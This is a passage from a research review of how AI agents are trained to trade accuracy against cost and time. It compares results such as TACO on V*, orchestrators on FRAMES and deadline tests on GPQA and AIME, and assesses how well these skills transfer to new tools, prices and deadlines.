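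Even without a price, the agents became faster. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, the trained agent was right 89.6% of the time and took 2.3 seconds per question. The next most accurate tool-using agent scored 88.7% and took 3.6 seconds. Other researchers had trained that agent on different data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. A comparison within the study is more informative. Responses became about 11% shorter during training with TACO and barely changed with ordinary GRPO. Feng, Wu and colleagues also improved a second base model with the method, but that agent used the same kind of image tool and faced no prices or deadlines.

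### New tools, prices and deadlines

An agent may learn a habit that suits its training conditions instead of learning to weigh cost. After training, the small model in *Calibrate-Then-Act* still tested first at every cost level, and the patience that Wang and Xu's model learned with coloured balls did not carry over to mathematics problems. Evaluating an agent under changed conditions can help to tell such a habit from a more general skill.

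The evidence on transfer is best for new tools. Su and colleagues replaced the models their orchestrator could call with ones it had not used in training, and its ability to choose useful models transferred better than its ability to limit cost. It still had the highest scores and the lowest cost of seven orchestrators, with 73.8% on FRAMES against 34.9% for untrained Qwen3-8B. But at 34.8 cents per question, it cost only 8% less than the untrained version, compared with two-thirds less with the original models.

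When Qian and colleagues added several models to xRouter's pool, accuracy stayed the same or improved on the four benchmarks they tried, but spending rose because the router chose stronger, more expensive models. Liu, Luo and colleagues added a larger executor at three times the price of the cheapest one. Their orchestrator improved on all seven benchmarks, while its average cost for each type of task changed by less than 10%. This second result is the strongest sign that an agent can use a new, expensive option without overusing it.

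Tests with new prices are much weaker. When Su and colleagues applied another provider's price list, their orchestrator's cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents with almost no change in accuracy. They present this as successful adaptation, but they don't report which models the orchestrator called, so it may have made the same choices at lower prices. They describe the tool definitions as containing names, descriptions and parameters but don't mention prices, so it is unclear whether the orchestrator was given the new ones. In E³-ORCH, the orchestrator's prompt includes only which executor is cheaper, not by how much, so it would stay the same if the expensive one went from twice the price to ten times. Qian and colleagues varied prices during training but report no test with new ones.

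Only Ma and colleagues tested different deadlines. They gave their model between 0.75 and 3 times its normal solving time. Averaged over these limits, its accuracy was higher than untrained Qwen3-8B's on all three sets of reasoning questions, by 12 points on GPQA but only 2.5 on AIME. The game results are weaker evidence of how the model handles new situations, because all four test games were among the 16 used in training. On the reasoning questions, the model's only tool was the timer, so it could adjust how long it thought but could not choose between a fast tool and a slow one.
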